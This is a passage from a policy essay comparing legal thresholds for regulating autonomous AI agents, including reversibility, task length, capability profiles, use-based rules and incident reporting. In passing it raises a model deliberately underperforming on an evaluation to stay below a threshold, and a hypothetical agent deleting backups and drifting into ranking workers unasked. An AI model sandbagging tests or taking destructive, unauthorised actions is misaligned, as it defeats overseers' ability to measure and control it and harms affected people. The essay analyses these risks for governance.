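Which company has the duty depends on whether a definition can be checked before release or only before use. A developer releases a model without knowing which passwords its customers will give it, so only the task-length test can be fully applied at that stage, and the developer has to pass it. Permissions, schedules and backups exist once a customer has configured the agent, so under the other three definitions the main duty falls on the customer. An autonomy certificate of the kind Feng and colleagues propose would help a little, since it covers both an agent's specifications and its operating environment.

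A reversibility threshold creates the best incentives, because a company can leave the law's scope by keeping deleted files for a month or making the agent write drafts, and both reduce the harm an agent can do. The task-length threshold creates the worst incentives. A developer whose model scores just above 40 hours gains more from a poor test result than from any safety measure. Evaluators would have to check whether the model underperformed on purpose or the developer tested it without its best tools.

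The effect of a last-intervention threshold would depend on what the law counts as an intervention. If a company must prove that a person exercised judgment, it has reason to design prompts that people can understand and to ask when the answer matters. But if any input counts, the company could comply most easily by showing a button every seven hours.

### Combined tests

The best of the four drafts already borrows from two others, so a drafter might as well combine them openly. Zheng and colleagues come close to doing so at their level A3, where an agent may act without approval only if someone can reverse the action or limit the damage. A legal threshold based on this idea would read: "This law applies to an agent that can act without a person deciding on the particular action, if the action could cause a loss of more than \$10,000 that nobody can reverse."

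This threshold covers the trading agent and the cloud-bill agent but not the chatbot or the coding agent. It gives the same results as the authority draft but doesn't rely on a list of dangerous actions such as deletion, so it would also cover an agent that caused the same loss in a way the drafters had not foreseen. Zheng and colleagues expect most business agents to operate at A3 or below, so a law of this kind would probably not cover most of them.

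The word "if" makes the rule easier to avoid, because a company can stay outside it either by adding a prompt that nobody reads or by underestimating the possible loss. Replacing "if" with "or" would prevent this, but the law would then cover all four systems, including the chatbot because of its payments and the coding agent because it runs unsupervised overnight. A legislature has to choose between covering too few systems and covering too many. Using "or" may be acceptable for a duty as light as keeping logs, but it would be excessive for a licence.

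Zheng and colleagues also advise against tying levels to benchmarks, which is a reason to keep task length out of the threshold. A regulator could still use task length to decide which agents to inspect first.

Other researchers would describe each agent with a profile instead of classifying it by a single threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions: autonomy (how far the agent acts without outside direction), efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), goal complexity (how elaborate its goals can be), and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle). Lassiter and Bent use five: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time.

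A profile keeps information that a single level discards, but a law still has to state what legal consequences follow from it. One shortcut is to add up the scores. For example, a regulator could score each of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions from 0 to 5 and register any agent with a total of 13 or more.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
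| Chatbot that asks | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Cloud-bill agent | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

These scores are invented but plausible, and adding them up ranks the two systems in the wrong order, because the chatbot's versatility outweighs the fact that it does nothing without permission. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that each dimension raises its own questions for governance, which suggests that profiles would be better used to attach separate duties to separate dimensions. High autonomy could bring a duty to prove that people make real decisions, high efficacy a duty to limit permissions and keep backups, and high generality a duty to test the agent in more kinds of work.

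Companies already do something similar. According to IMDA, the drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels by their permissions, human oversight, access to data and other factors. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review. Those at the highest levels need software that enforces policy while they run, and MSD is building that software before it allows such agents. A company can adjust its scheme whenever it misjudges an agent, but a statute needs dimensions that different inspectors would score the same way. Lassiter and Bent tried to collect tests for each of their five dimensions and found that evaluation is still limited or inconsistent in places.

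Neither profile has a dimension for reversibility or for what the agent's principal has authorised. Those two facts mattered most in the cloud-bill example, so a regulator who adopted either profile would have to add them.

### Regulating use or harm instead

A legislature could also leave autonomy out of its thresholds, as EU law already largely does. An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants will have the AI Act's high-risk duties whether a person approves each step or the system works alone for a week. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine depends on whether the system interacts with people. That duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). *AI Agents Under EU Law* extends this approach by sorting agents into nine deployment categories and matching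 the actions in each to the rules they trigger.

The case for this approach is that it regulates what people care about. A rejected applicant has the same interest in a fair decision whether the employer's agent ran for a minute or a month. Nobody can change what a system is used for by clicking "continue" or dividing the work among subagents. Regulators in banking, medicine and employment also know their fields, so a banking regulator can recognise a bad loan decision without a theory of autonomy.

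But a list of uses suits agents less well than it suits programs built for one job. The cloud-bill agent is probably not on the list, even though it can destroy a company's accounts. An agent can also move from one use to another during a run. Suppose the cloud-bill agent finds that unused software licences are a large cost, then starts ranking contractors by how much they work, to recommend whose accounts to close. That moves it towards managing workers, a high-risk use, although nobody chose that use. The provider of a general-purpose agent may be unable to predict such uses.

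Regulating harm requires no list. If an agent destroys a customer's data, its operator pays, regardless of who clicked or when. The operator can then choose its own precautions, which it usually understands better than a regulator does. This works well when the loss is a sum of money the operator can afford, but badly when the victims can't trace the cause, when the damage exceeds what the operator owns, or when money is a poor remedy, as with published medical records.

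The cloud-bill deletion may not be a matter for the law at all. If the company lost only its own records, it bore the loss from its own mistake. The case for regulation depends on harm to other people, such as employees whose pay records were in the backup or customers whose orders were stored there.

Crash reporting offers a middle course between waiting for lawsuits and licensing agents in advance. NHTSA says it defined a crash broadly and objectively so that companies would make fewer subjective judgments about what to report. A rule for agents could require a report whenever an agent took any step in a run that led to someone outside the company losing more than \$10,000 or having private data exposed. The rule would need a test for whether an agent was involved, but not for how autonomous it was. The reports would show regulators which kinds of agent cause trouble.

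Applying a law can require the concept of autonomy even if the law doesn't use the word. If a law requires human approval before an agent deletes the last copy of a person's records, a court will eventually have to decide whether a nominal click counts as approval. The same difficulty will arise under Article 14 from December 2027, when companies must show that people can effectively oversee systems the Act classifies by use.
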